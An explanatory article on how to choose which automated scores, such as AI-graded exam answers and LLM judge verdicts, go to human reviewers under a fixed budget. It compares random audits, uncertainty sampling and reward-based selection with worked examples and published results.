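# Selecting which AI scores to send for human review under a fixed budget

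## Checking some AI scores when people cannot check them all

Automated systems grade essays, mark spoken exams, flag suspicious payments and judge the answers of other AI systems. They produce scores much faster than people can check them. An organisation that can afford human review for only some scores must choose which ones to send, and the best choice depends on what the review is for.

Suppose that a thousand exam candidates each record spoken answers to six prompts. A program gives every answer a level on the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for proficient speakers. Each of these 6,000 levels is an AI score, meaning the grade, label or verdict that an automated system gives to one item. The exam board combines each candidate's six levels into a global score, the overall result that universities and employers see. Examiners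 have time to listen to 1,200 answers. This number is the review budget, and the fraction of all the scores that it covers, here 20%, is the reviewed share.

### From an examiner on every response to none

In *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021) compared two English tests. In TOEFL, run by the American organisation ETS, a human scored every response, a machine acted as second rater, and another human settled their disagreements. TOEFL cost about $230, while the Duolingo English Test, scored only by machines, cost $49. Singla and colleagues attributed much of the price difference to the human raters, and argued that a test without any human rater is less reliable.

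They also wrote, incorrectly, that no existing system worked in the range between. Xu, Brenchley and colleagues (2020), in *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test*, had already described one, Linguaskill, a Cambridge test in which rules send doubtful responses to examiners. Over 9,286 tests, the machine alone gave the same CEFR grade as the examiners 56.8% of the time. With the rules in place, agreement rose to 95.6%. Part of that rise is automatic, because an examiner's mark replaces the machine's on every flagged response, and the first version of the rules flagged a large proportion of responses.

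Most large tests are now scored entirely or partly by AI. Since January 2026, an AI engine has scored the speaking and writing sections of TOEFL, with human ratings used to train and oversee it, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025). The test-preparation site TOEFL Resources quotes another ETS document saying that human raters review a sample of the machine-scored responses. Pearson describes its PTE test as primarily AI scored, with human experts helping to detect copied answers. According to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026), AI still scores every answer and agrees with human scores about 85% of the time, roughly the rate at which two humans agree. Regulators may limit this automation. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* cites guidelines from the British exam regulator Ofqual under which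 AI cannot be the only means of determining a result.

### Accuracy and quadratic weighted kappa

Accuracy is the share of AI scores that match the score a human expert would give. An exam board can compute it over single responses (item-level accuracy) or over global scores. The two can differ because two errors on one candidate's answers may cancel, and a small error may disappear when scores are averaged. Singla and colleagues judge an exam by its global scores because those decide admissions and interviews.

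Accuracy counts a near miss and a large error equally. Exam researchers therefore also report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement between two raters, corrects it for chance and penalises large disagreements more. *DSBench* (2024), a collection of data-science tasks, includes the standard formula. It starts with the sum of the squared differences between the two raters' grades on each response. This is divided by the average sum expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of grades but assigned them independently of the other. QWK is 1 minus the result.

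For example, an examiner might grade ten responses on a three-level scale, giving three of them level 1, four level 2 and three level 3. Scorer A matches the examiner on eight, but gives one level-1 response a 2 and one level-2 response a 1. Scorer B also matches on eight, but gives one level-1 response a 3 and one level-3 response a 1. Both scorers give each level as often as the examiner does, so the chance figure is the same for both. Random pairing would produce, on average, 4.8 responses with a gap of one level and 1.8 with a gap of two. With weights of 1 for a one-level gap and 4 for a two-level gap, the chance figure is 4.8 × 1 + 1.8 × 4 = 12.

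| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sum of squared gaps | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Sum expected by chance | 12 | 12 |
| QWK | 1 − 2/12 = 0.83 | 1 − 8/12 = 0.33 |

(The full formula also divides every squared gap by a constant that depends on the length of the scale. The constant cancels.)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows the convention that 0.60 to 0.80 is substantial agreement and 0.80 or above is almost perfect. It also warns that QWK shifts with the distribution of scores and the definition of the scale, so values from different exams are not directly comparable.

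### Three uses of a human check

When an examiner listens to an answer and enters a mark, the mark can correct the AI score for that answer. It can also help estimate how often the AI is wrong across all 6,000 answers, or help train a better model.

Real systems combine these uses. Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing* describes exams in which examiners review the responses picked out by a confidence model or a check for unusual answers, and also mark a random share to monitor the machine. In Linguaskill, the examiners' marks also go back into training. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) builds the third use into a large language model (LLM) grader for short exam answers. Teachers correct the doubtful grades, and the model is retrained on their corrections before the next batch.

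Answers chosen for correcting scores can be a poor choice for estimating the overall error rate. For correction, a check is most useful when it finds a wrong score that matters. Suppose the examiners use their 1,200 checks on the most doubtful answers and find 700 errors. They have fixed 700 scores, but the 58% error rate among the checked answers is a poor guide to the other 4,800, which were left unchecked because they looked safe. To estimate the overall error rate, the board needs a sample in which every answer had a known chance of selection, called its inclusion probability. Singla and colleagues therefore treated the answers they had picked for correction as unfit for estimation and drew a second sample.

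Selecting scores to estimate overall quality is different from selecting them to find errors. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared ways to use a fixed number of human labels to measure the quality of AI systems. They recommend starting with a simple method that sorts the items into groups by automatic score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and combines the groups' average human scores. Selecting answers to train a model is different again, because the answer that would teach the model most may not be one whose grade affects any candidate.

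All three uses take time from the same people. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, points out that having an analyst audit a payment the machine would have handled alone uses review capacity today but yields evidence only later. Correction is the main subject from here on.

### Three selection rules and the random baseline

Random sampling gives every score the same chance of review; when the purpose is to measure errors, the usual name for it is a random audit. Uncertainty sampling picks scores by how likely the AI is to be wrong. Reward-based selection picks them by the expected effect of a correction on the final result, such as a candidate's global score. ("Reward" here has nothing to do with the training signal of reinforcement learning.)

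Random sampling sets the mark that the other two have to beat, and its value follows from a short calculation. Let the machine produce *N* scores, of which a fraction *e* are wrong, and let examiners review a share *b* of them at random. They check *bN* scores. The draw takes no account of quality, so on average a fraction *e* of the checked scores are wrong, which makes *ebN* errors. Assume a perfect reviewer, who corrects every one of these and spoils no score that was right. Dividing by *N* gives the gain:

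gain in item-level accuracy = *b* × *e*

Reviewing a random fraction *b* of the answers raises accuracy from 1 − *e* to 1 − *e* + *be*, where *e* is the machine's error rate. In the exam, suppose the machine is right on 75% of answers. Reviewing 20% at random then adds 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, which raises accuracy from 75% to 80%. Of the 1,200 checks, about 300 find an error and about 900 confirm a score that was already right. The number of errors found varies only a little by chance, and in 95% of draws it would lie between roughly 274 and 326.

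The gain rises linearly with the budget, by 2.5 points for every 600 checks. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive the same linear relationship for a related problem, in which a language model recomputes some of its answers instead of passing them to a person. The slope there is the average change in correctness, which can be negative because a second attempt sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. With a perfect human reviewer, the slope is *e*. Gulati and Wunder also point out that random choice already brings a gain, so a selection rule, in human review too, should be credited only with what it adds beyond random choice on the same budget.

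Error recall is the share of all wrong AI scores that falls inside the reviewed set. Under random sampling it equals the reviewed share, which is 20% in the example. A perfect reviewer raises accuracy by the error rate *e* times the error recall. A rule that caught half of the 1,500 errors with the same 1,200 checks would raise accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 5 under random sampling. If every check found an error, the gain would be 20 points and accuracy would reach 95%. At this budget, a better selection rule can therefore add at most 15 points over random sampling.

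Residual error, the error rate among the scores that nobody reviewed, falls as recall rises. Gulati and Wunder calculate it as *e* × (1 − recall) / (1 − *b*), where *e* is the error rate before review and *b* is the share of scores reviewed. Random review leaves it at 25%, because the reviewed answers are no more likely to contain errors than the rest. Catching half of the errors lowers it to 15.6%. These figures are for single answers, and correcting an answer may not change the candidate's global score.

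### Fixed budget or fixed threshold

In the example, the board starts with a fixed budget of 1,200 checks. It can rank all 6,000 scores from most to least worth checking and check the top 1,200. Gulati and Wunder note that only the order matters for this. The ranking can be based on confidence, a number that expresses how likely an AI score is to be right, even if the confidence is not calibrated. (It is calibrated if, for instance, scores with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.) Singla and colleagues instead give each score a weight and draw scores at random, with higher-weighted scores more likely to be chosen. This spreads the checks more widely but misses some of the scores at the top of the list.

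Many working systems start from a threshold instead. They keep the machine's score if its confidence reaches a set value; otherwise, they send the item to a person. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) set out this scheme for short exam answers. Linguaskill uses several cut-offs at once, for audio quality, speech recognition quality and the grader's confidence. A threshold is more practical when answers arrive one at a time, because the system can decide on each immediately, whereas a ranking needs the whole batch.

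With a threshold, though, the reviewers' workload can no longer be chosen directly. Raikote and colleagues aimed for a QWK of at least 0.80 on the automatically graded answers in three datasets. The machine could grade between 35% and 65% of the answers, depending on the dataset, and teachers had to grade the rest. The workload depends just as much on the quality target. Chakravarty, Brenchley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Marker Scoring Accuracy through Ordinal Confidence Modelling in Educational Assessments*, tested confidence models for a written English exam. With their benchmark model, the exam board could release 92% of the machine's scores if it accepted 95% agreement with examiners on the CEFR level, but only 30% if it required complete agreement, which raised the share left for humans from 8% to 70%. Deng warns that a permissive threshold can overwhelm fraud investigators.

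A threshold also depends on the confidence values themselves, whereas a ranking needs only their order. Raikote and colleagues found that their model, before calibration, gave confidence near 0.99 even to wrong grades, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have flagged very few grades for review. A threshold that meets its accuracy target on one set of answers can also miss it on the next. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), one method with a threshold set for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2% on answers not used to set it, an error rate nearly twice the intended one.

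Accuracy at a given review budget and the share of answers automated at a target accuracy are easy to convert into each other. The best method in *Confidence scores for gated automation* automated 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy, leaving 38% for human review. The AI alone was right 81% of the time. Errors among the automated answers came to about 3% of all answers, so with perfect reviewers the final accuracy would be about 97%. Random review of the same share would have reached 81% + 0.38 × 19%, or about 88%.

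## Uncertainty sampling, which checks the scores most likely to be wrong

Uncertainty sampling needs a value for each AI score that reflects how likely the score is to be wrong. The exam board can use these values either to rank its 6,000 scores or to weight a random draw of 1,200. Published methods differ mainly in where the uncertainty value comes from.

### Uncertainty from the machine's past record

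Singla and colleagues took the value from earlier answers that both the machine and a human had scored. They arranged these scores in a human-machine agreement matrix, with one row for each score the machine can assign. The entries in a row are the probabilities of each possible human score, given that machine score. A perfect machine's matrix would have a 1 where the two scores match and 0 everywhere else.

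Their example has six levels, with B1 and B2 each split into a low and a high half. Of the answers that the machine placed at Low B1, humans agreed on 61% and gave High B1 to another 27%. The full row is 0.0057, 0.61, 0.27, 0.11, 0.0029, 0.

The uncertainty of a level is the cross-entropy between its row and the perfect row, which for Low B1 is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. To compute it, multiply each entry of the perfect row by the natural logarithm of the matching entry in the real row, add up the products and reverse the sign. The zeros remove every term but one:

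uncertainty of Low B1 = −ln 0.61 ≈ 0.49

The uncertainty of a score level depends only on how often humans agreed with the machine. A level where the machine tends to miss by one step gets the same uncertainty as a level where it misses by three steps equally often. A level with perfect past agreement gets zero uncertainty, so its answers are never eligible for review.

Singla and colleagues gave each response the uncertainty of its machine-assigned level. They divided each value by the total to form a probability distribution, then drew responses from it without replacement until they reached the budget.

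Suppose that the board's machine uses only three levels and assigns each to 2,000 answers. Past agreement is 90% for one level, 75% for another and 60% for the third, so overall accuracy is 75%, as before. A weighted draw of 1,200 answers then gives, on average:

| Past agreement | Weight (−ln of agreement) | Answers checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 155 | 16 |
| 75% | 0.288 | 396 | 99 |
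| 60% | 0.511 | 649 | 259 |
| Total | | 1,200 | 374 |

Random sampling would find 300 errors, so the weighting raises the gain in accuracy from 5 points to 6.2. If the board sorted the answers instead of drawing them, all 1,200 checks would go to the least reliable level and find 480 errors, a gain of 8 points.

Even then, 720 checks would confirm a score that was already right. The method can't avoid them because it gives all 2,000 answers at that level the same uncertainty, whether the candidate spoke clearly or mumbled through traffic noise. This is probably one reason uncertainty sampling barely beat random sampling for the trained scoring models in the exam experiment. But the method needs only the machine's scores and a record of past agreement, so a board could use it with a scoring engine bought from a vendor.

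### Signals that differ from one answer to the next

To choose which of two answers with the same machine score to review, the board needs a signal that can differ between them. *Balancing Cost and Quality* tested three such signals in 2022, using a scorer built on the language model BERT and trained on marked short answers.

The simplest measure of confidence was class probability. The scorer computes a probability for each possible score and assigns the most probable one, and that score's probability can serve as the measure of confidence.

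Another was the trust score, which compares a new answer with the training examples. Inside the scorer, each answer is a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. Let *d*₁ be the distance from the new answer to the nearest training answer with the score that the machine has just assigned, and *d*₂ the distance to the nearest one with any other score. Then:

trust score = *d*₂ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

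If the nearest example with the same score is 2 units away and the nearest with a different score is 6 units away, the trust score is 0.75. If the distances are reversed, the trust score falls to 0.25, a sign that the new answer looks more like answers that earned a different score.

The last signal came from Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts a score and its variance. A large variance means low confidence.

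On ten English and seventeen Japanese questions, keeping only the more confident scores lowered the average error with each of the three signals. No signal was clearly better than the others at keeping errors near a chosen limit.

All three signals need a scorer trained on marked answers. An LLM can grade without such training, and its confidence usually comes from one of three sources: a number that the prompt asks for along with the grade (stated confidence), the share of runs that agree when the same prompt is repeated, or the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its verdict (token probability), where the software gives access to them.

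### How well the confidence of LLM graders works

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals on seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The models decided whether a student's answer met a rubric item. The answers came from three datasets: long chemistry answers (RiceChem), short school science answers (SciEntsBank) and short answers about electronics (Beetle). The models were right on roughly 70% to 79% of the items.

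Two measures describe the quality of a confidence signal. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of grades with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. The gap in each group is the absolute difference between its average confidence and its share of correct grades. A grader that is right 75% of the time but always has 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.15. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures only how well the signal ranks correct grades above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

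For the four larger models, averaged over the three datasets, the results were:

| Confidence signal | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Stated confidence was the best calibrated signal on every dataset, and it used a fifth as much computing as five runs. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend it for deciding which grades to automate. In their best runs, a strict threshold with a 5% error rate would release only 11% to 20% of the grades unchecked.

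*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) ranks the signals differently. In its tests of one model, gpt-oss-20b, on 4,562 SciEntsBank answers, agreement among repeated runs had the lowest ECE, at 0.03, followed by stated confidence at 0.05 and token probability at 0.10. The rankings may differ largely because Cong and colleagues first used human-marked answers to recalibrate each signal, whereas Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured raw confidences. Stated confidence may therefore be the best choice only until a board has marked answers to recalibrate with.

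Cong and colleagues also combined all three signals with the answer's length and a measure of ambiguity to make a hybrid. To measure ambiguity, they grouped marked answers with similar wording and looked at how mixed the human marks were within each group. A new answer gets the highest ambiguity value if humans marked half of the group it resembles correct and half incorrect, and zero if they marked the whole group the same way. This is similar to the agreement matrix, except that it uses the past record for a type of answer instead of for a machine score.

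The model alone graded 70.4% of the answers correctly. Accuracy rose to about 90% when the 40% of grades with the lowest confidence were set aside. If reviewers graded that 40% without error, final accuracy would be 94%, compared with 82% if they reviewed a random 40% instead. The low-confidence 40% would contain about 80% of the model's errors.

That is a strong result, but the hybrid needed human marks on a tenth of the answers before it could work. Including those, people would see 46% of the answers. Reviewing a random 46% would bring accuracy to 84%, so the hybrid keeps most of its advantage. However, the marked tenth was a random sample from the same pool as the test answers, so the experiment does not show how the hybrid would perform on an exam with new questions.

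### Why poor calibration need not spoil a ranking

Under a fixed budget, the board only needs to know which 1,200 answers are the most doubtful. A grader with confidence 0.99 on every correct grade and 0.97 on every wrong one is badly calibrated, since its wrong grades have almost the same confidence as its right ones, but ranking its grades from least to most confident would still put every error first. A grader that is right 75% of the time and always has confidence 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the board choose what to review because it is the same for every grade.

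The larger models show the same split between calibration and ranking, on a smaller scale. Token probability was far worse calibrated than stated confidence but ordered the grades about as well. A board with a fixed budget could therefore use either, though one with a threshold would have good reason to prefer stated confidence.

For the same reason, recalibration often makes no difference to a ranking. Raikote and colleagues corrected the confidences of their grader by temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-probabilities by a constant and converts the results back into probabilities. When there are only two possible grades, this stretches or squeezes the whole confidence scale but keeps every answer in its place, so the examiners would see the same 1,200 answers as before. (With three or more grades, some answers can change places.)

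This argument fails if the confidences are distorted more for some answers than for others. Suppose they are accurate on familiar questions but 20 points too high on a new one. In a single ranking of all answers, those to the new question will rank too low, and examiners will check too few of them. Ranking the answers to each question separately would solve that problem, but the board would then need another way to divide its checks among the questions.

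An AUC of 0.63 is also low. It means that in 37% of pairs of one correct and one wrong grade, the wrong grade has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. If the confidences of correct and wrong grades in the exam follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and a quarter of the scores are wrong, 1,200 checks would find about 460 of the 1,500 errors, compared with 300 for random sampling. Accuracy would rise by 7.7 points instead of 5, about as much as with the simple three-level ranking in the earlier example.

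### Confidence-based and random check sets compared

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with random review. Its scenario is a disaster manager who uses an LLM to sort tweets and has time to check 20% of its labels. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) labelled tweets from sixteen disasters. For six disasters, the models labelled each tweet as useful or not useful for humanitarian aid. For the other ten, they sorted tweets into five types of information, such as damage to buildings or offers of help.

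The model then responded to a second prompt by estimating the probability that its label was right. The 20% of tweets with the lowest probabilities formed the check set. The calculation assumed that the manager would correct every wrong label in that set.

There were 64 combinations of model and disaster. Averaging over all of them in the paper's full tables gives:

| Tweets checked | Accuracy after review |
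|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Random 20% | 84.1% |
| Least confident 20% | 87.7% |
| Best possible 20% | 95.7% |

The confidence-based sets caught a little under 40% of the errors, about twice as many as random sets. They beat random sets in 58 of the 64 comparisons, tied in five and lost in one, where reviewing Mistral's least confident labels on a Vanuatu cyclone gave 84% accuracy and reviewing a random set gave 86%. The gain over random selection depended on the model. On the first task, it was almost 8 points for GPT-4o but less than 2 for Llama and Mistral. A board that wants to use stated confidence should therefore test it on its own grader.

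The researchers also tried selecting the check set in one step, by giving the model up to 100 labelled tweets and asking it for the most doubtful ones. The models sometimes returned the wrong number of tweets, repeated some, or altered their identifiers, and their choices changed when the list was shuffled. GPT-4o's sets still beat random ones on every disaster. For an earthquake in Chile, accuracy was 91% with these sets, compared with 85% when the model assessed one tweet at a time. All four models date from 2024, so these problems with long lists may not apply to current models.

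A manual check of some of the selected tweets showed that many contained several types of information and could fit more than one category. Confidence can therefore be low because an item is hard for anyone to classify, and human review may not settle it.

### Bunched confidences and new questions

LLM confidences tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 86% of the stated confidences and token probabilities were above 0.8. Closely clustered values can still be ranked if they differ, but exact ties cannot. When the same researchers ran each prompt five times, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of the grades. At that rate, the runs would disagree on only about 630 of the exam's 6,000 answers, and the board would have to choose its other 570 checks at random from answers with identical confidence. More runs per answer would break some of the ties but would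 take more computing.

New questions are a more serious problem, because the confidence signal can deteriorate along with the grades. Raikote and colleagues found that a confidence threshold can work well or badly. In a university data-mining course, it clearly separated better grades from worse ones. The grades their system accepted had a QWK of 0.882 against the teachers' grades. For the answers it sent to a human, the model's own grades had a QWK of only 0.535 and an average error 3.1 times as large. But this test had only 131 answers, of which the system accepted about 46, and existing marks stood in for the teachers' corrections.

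In the paper's other tests, the gap in QWK between accepted and rejected answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.62. The smallest gap came from SciEntsBank, where every test question was new to the model. After the second round of corrections, the system accepted 43% of the answers with a QWK of 0.410, hardly better than the 0.327 for the answers it rejected. Raikote and colleagues attribute this to a temporary change in the kind of answers. After the next round, the QWK for accepted answers was back at 0.715. Teachers who relied on the threshold between those rounds would have released many poor grades, and the confidence values would not have revealed the problem.

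No single correction suited all three datasets. Raikote and colleagues describe their raw model as overconfident, but the best temperature for the data-mining course made the confidences more extreme, while the other two datasets needed less extreme ones. A board would need fresh human marks to find out whether the confidences are too high or too low on a new exam.

### Confident errors

If the board always reviews the least confident scores, an examiner will never see an error made with high confidence, no matter how many exams the board repeats this on. A random draw weighted toward less confident scores gives such an error a small chance of being reviewed.

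For example, an intrusion detection program that has learned to recognise known attacks may label a new type of attack harmless with high confidence. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) looks for such errors by comparing each item with its neighbours in a network. An item labelled harmless among many labelled as attacks may be an error, or it may be a shared server that normally connects to infected machines. The paper's method, PairAudit, learns which patterns are normal for items with similar features and treats the others as suspicious.

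PairAudit tests this new ranking before relying on it. The proposed change would replace up to a third of the usual uncertainty-based list with suspicious items from outside it. A reviewer labels randomly drawn pairs, each with one item that would enter the list and one that would leave it. If the labels make it at least 95% probable that the rest of the exchange will find more errors, PairAudit completes the exchange. If the probability falls below 5%, it keeps the original items. All the labels used for the test count towards the budget.

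Tao and Jiang tested the method on four security datasets with a budget of 10%, withholding one type of attack from training in each dataset. They assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. The table gives the average number of errors corrected. The trust score is the distance-based signal described earlier.

| Dataset | Checks | Uncertainty sampling | Trust score | PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
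| UNSW | 2,531 | 225 | 201 | 328 |
| CICIDS | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,984 | 1,887 |
| X-IIoTID | 1,419 | 440 | 399 | 781 |
| TON | 1,141 | 383 | 550 | 463 |

PairAudit corrected 21% to 77% more errors than uncertainty sampling on all four datasets. The trust score corrected more errors than PairAudit on two of them but fewer than uncertainty sampling on the other two. The datasets also suited PairAudit, because Tao and Jiang chose them after the fact and all four involve an unfamiliar attack, where uncertainty is most likely to mislead.

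In a control test on a network of physics researchers, the suspicious items were a bad choice. Swapping them in without a trial would have cut the number of corrections from 1,120 to 863. PairAudit rejected the swap after 66 labels and finished with 1,097 corrections. The trial therefore lost 23 corrections, which is small compared with the loss of 257 it avoided. A similar trial could let an exam board try a new confidence signal without committing its whole budget to it, although nobody appears to have tested this on exam scores.

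### Other evidence about which verdicts to check

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reach a verdict, and these steps may contain signs of error that the final confidence score misses. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* (2026) uses them to choose which labels people should check when AI systems judge whether a generated image matches its description. A separate model processes the reasoning step by step, estimates whether a human would disagree with the outcome, and can send the case to a person before the AI has finished, which saves computing as well as review time. The method produced more accurate labels than several alternatives with the same human budget. It would help with exam scores only if an AI grader's written reasoning helps predict its errors.

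*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of human checks to correct many other verdicts by LLM judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. People check some of the uncertain verdicts, and AURA learns from these checks where the judge tends to disagree with humans. It then reverses similar verdicts that no one has checked.

On coding questions, GPT-5.4 agreed with human preferences 63.9% of the time. With about 101 human checks on 2,949 comparisons, AURA raised this to 67.2%. Correcting the same number of randomly chosen verdicts would have added only about 1.2 points, so much of the improvement must have come from verdicts that nobody checked. For Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker judge, AURA raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks on 8,884 comparisons, though the result varied by almost 10 points from run to run.

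Choosing which verdicts to check contributed little to these gains. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA added 3.3 points when it chose the checks itself and 2.8 when it drew them at random. When Zhang and colleagues switched off training for the component that compares verdicts, random checks added 2.6 points, while chosen checks added only 1.2.

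## Reward-based selection, which checks the scores whose correction changes the result

Correcting a wrong score on one answer does not always change the candidate's global score. Uncertainty sampling does not distinguish such errors from those that lose someone a university place. Singla and colleagues therefore proposed reward sampling, which weights each answer by how much a correction is likely to change the global score. In their exam experiment, it beat both random and uncertainty sampling for all four trained scoring models.

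### How reward sampling works

The board starts from the same human-machine agreement matrix as before, but it now needs the whole row, including the probabilities of each kind of mistake. Take one answer that the machine scored *m*. For each score *c* that a human might give, the board reads the probability of *c* from the row for *m*. It then replaces *m* with *c*, keeps the candidate's other scores, and works out how far the global score moves. The expected reward is the sum of these movements, each multiplied by its probability:

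expected reward = Σ *p*(*c* | *m*) × | global score with *c* − global score with *m* |

The sum runs over all possible human scores *c*. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a correction that raises the global score by one level counts as much as one that lowers it by one level.

Many answers have an expected reward of zero because no likely correction would change the result. Singla and colleagues add 0.001 to every value so that each answer has some chance of review. The weighted draw then works as in uncertainty sampling.

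Suppose the board numbers its six levels from 1 to 6, so Low B1 is 2, and computes the global score as the mean of six answer scores, rounding halves up. Candidates X and Y each have an answer that the machine scored Low B1. The matrix row for that score is the one given earlier (0.0057, 0.61, 0.27, 0.11, 0.0029, 0). X's other five scores add up to 12, and Y's add up to 10.

X has a total of 14 and a mean of 2.33, which rounds to 2. If an examiner gave the answer a 3, the total would be 15 and the mean 2.5, so X's global score would rise to 3. A 4 or a 5 would also raise the global score to 3, while a 1 would leave it at 2. The expected reward is 0.27 + 0.11 + 0.0029 = 0.383.

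Y has a total of 12 and a mean of exactly 2. A 3 or a 4 from the examiner would lift the mean to 2.17 or 2.33, which both round to 2. Only a 5 or a 6 would raise the global score, and their probabilities in the row are 0.0029 and 0, so Y's expected reward is 0.003.

With 0.001 added to each, the values are 0.3839 and 0.0039, so X's answer is about 98 times as likely to be drawn first. Uncertainty sampling would give both answers the same weight, 0.49.

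The next table repeats the calculation for a Low B1 answer from other candidates.

| Sum of the other five scores | Mean of all six | Global score | Human scores that would change it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.83 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 (Y) | 2.00 | 2 | 5, 6 | 0.003 |
| 11 | 2.17 | 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.113 |
| 12 (X) | 2.33 | 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.383 |
| 13 | 2.50 | 3 | 1 | 0.006 |

The candidate in the last row is right on a boundary, closer to it than X, but has almost no expected reward. The candidate would drop a level only if an examiner lowered the answer's score to 1, and examiners have rarely done that to answers the machine placed at Low B1. A rule based only on distance to the nearest boundary would not account for this.

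### The value of information

Decision theory measures the worth of a check by its value of information, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. A check is therefore worth nothing if the decision would be the same whatever the checker found.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this into a score for ranking cases. They start with the action that looks best on the model's probabilities alone. For each report a human reviewer might give, they update the probabilities and calculate the loss from keeping the original action instead of switching to the new best one. They call this loss "boundary regret" because it is above zero only when the update moves the probabilities across the boundary between one action and another.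 They proved in the proof-checking language Lean that the average boundary regret over the reviewer's possible reports equals the value of the review.

For example, a model gives a patient a 60% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist's reading would either raise this to 90% or lower it to 30%, with equal probability. Treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated earns 1 point, and either mistake earns 0. At 60%, the hospital treats. If the reading lowers the chance to 30%, treating is worth 0.3 points on average and not treating is worth 0.7, so changing the decision gains 0.4 points. If the reading raises the chance to 90%, the hospital still treats and the reading gains nothing. Since each outcome is equally likely, asking the radiologist is worth 0.2 points on average.

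Now suppose treating a sick patient is worth 5 points. Even if the chance of illness is only 30%, treatment is worth 1.5 points, against 0.7 for no treatment. The hospital will treat whatever the reading shows, so the reading has no value, even though the radiologist knows as much as before.

Shah and colleagues found the same effect in real readings. They paired a chest X-ray model with five radiologists on 500 images and five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When missed diseases and false alarms were treated as equally bad, the readings that improved the model's predictions most also tended to have the most decision value. The correlation across cases within each combination averaged 0.48. It fell to −0.05 when a missed disease was treated as five times as bad as a false alarm. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed disease, 18 of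 the 25 combinations had no reading with any estimated decision value. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most, 97% of the readings would have changed nothing.

They also tested the score with review budgets of 5% to 50%. It chose better cases than selection by uncertainty did when readings could often change the action. When readings could rarely change it, the score did no better than a simple ranking by distance to the decision boundary.

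Reward sampling is a special case of this theory. Suppose the board's loss is the distance between the global score it publishes and the one examiners would have given. Suppose too that the examiner is always right and that the machine scored the candidate's other five answers correctly. The expected loss before the check then equals the expected reward, and the loss afterwards is zero, so the formula measures how much a check reduces the board's expected loss.

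The condition about the other five answers is a strong one. Suppose all six of Y's answers are at Low B1. The formula gives an expected reward of only 0.003 for checking any one of them, but three upward corrections of one level each would take Y's total from 12 to 15 and the global score from 2 to 3. If the machine's errors on the six answers were independent, examiners who listened to all six would raise Y's result about 57% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since six matching scores are some evidence that Y belongs at that level. A method that changes one score at a time can't find candidates like Y. To find them, the board would have to estimate the value of checking several of a candidate's answers together, which takes more computing but no new data.

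The formula also counts any change in the global score as a gain. Suppose the machine scored one of a candidate's answers a level too high and another a level too low. The errors cancel, so the global score is right. If an examiner corrects only one, the global score may become wrong.

The formula also differs from the theory in assuming that the board must either check an answer or keep the machine's score. If humans had always given High B1 when the machine gave Low B1, reward sampling would put many of these answers at the top of the list, even though the board could fix them all by adding one level, without listening to any. The real Low B1 row shows a bias in the same direction, since humans gave a higher score 38% of the time and a lower one less than 1% of the time. A board would do well to correct such a bias first and use its checks on what it still can't predict.

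### Second ratings near a pass mark

Licensing exams have a simpler version of the problem, because usually only the pass-fail boundary matters. *Evaluating Targeted Double Scoring for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders* (Miao, Sinharay and colleagues, 2023) describes how ETS handles it in an exam for future school leaders. One rater scores each response. If the first rating falls in a critical score range, set in advance, a second rater scores the response independently. The range covers the scores for which another rating would make the pass-fail decision considerably more reliable.

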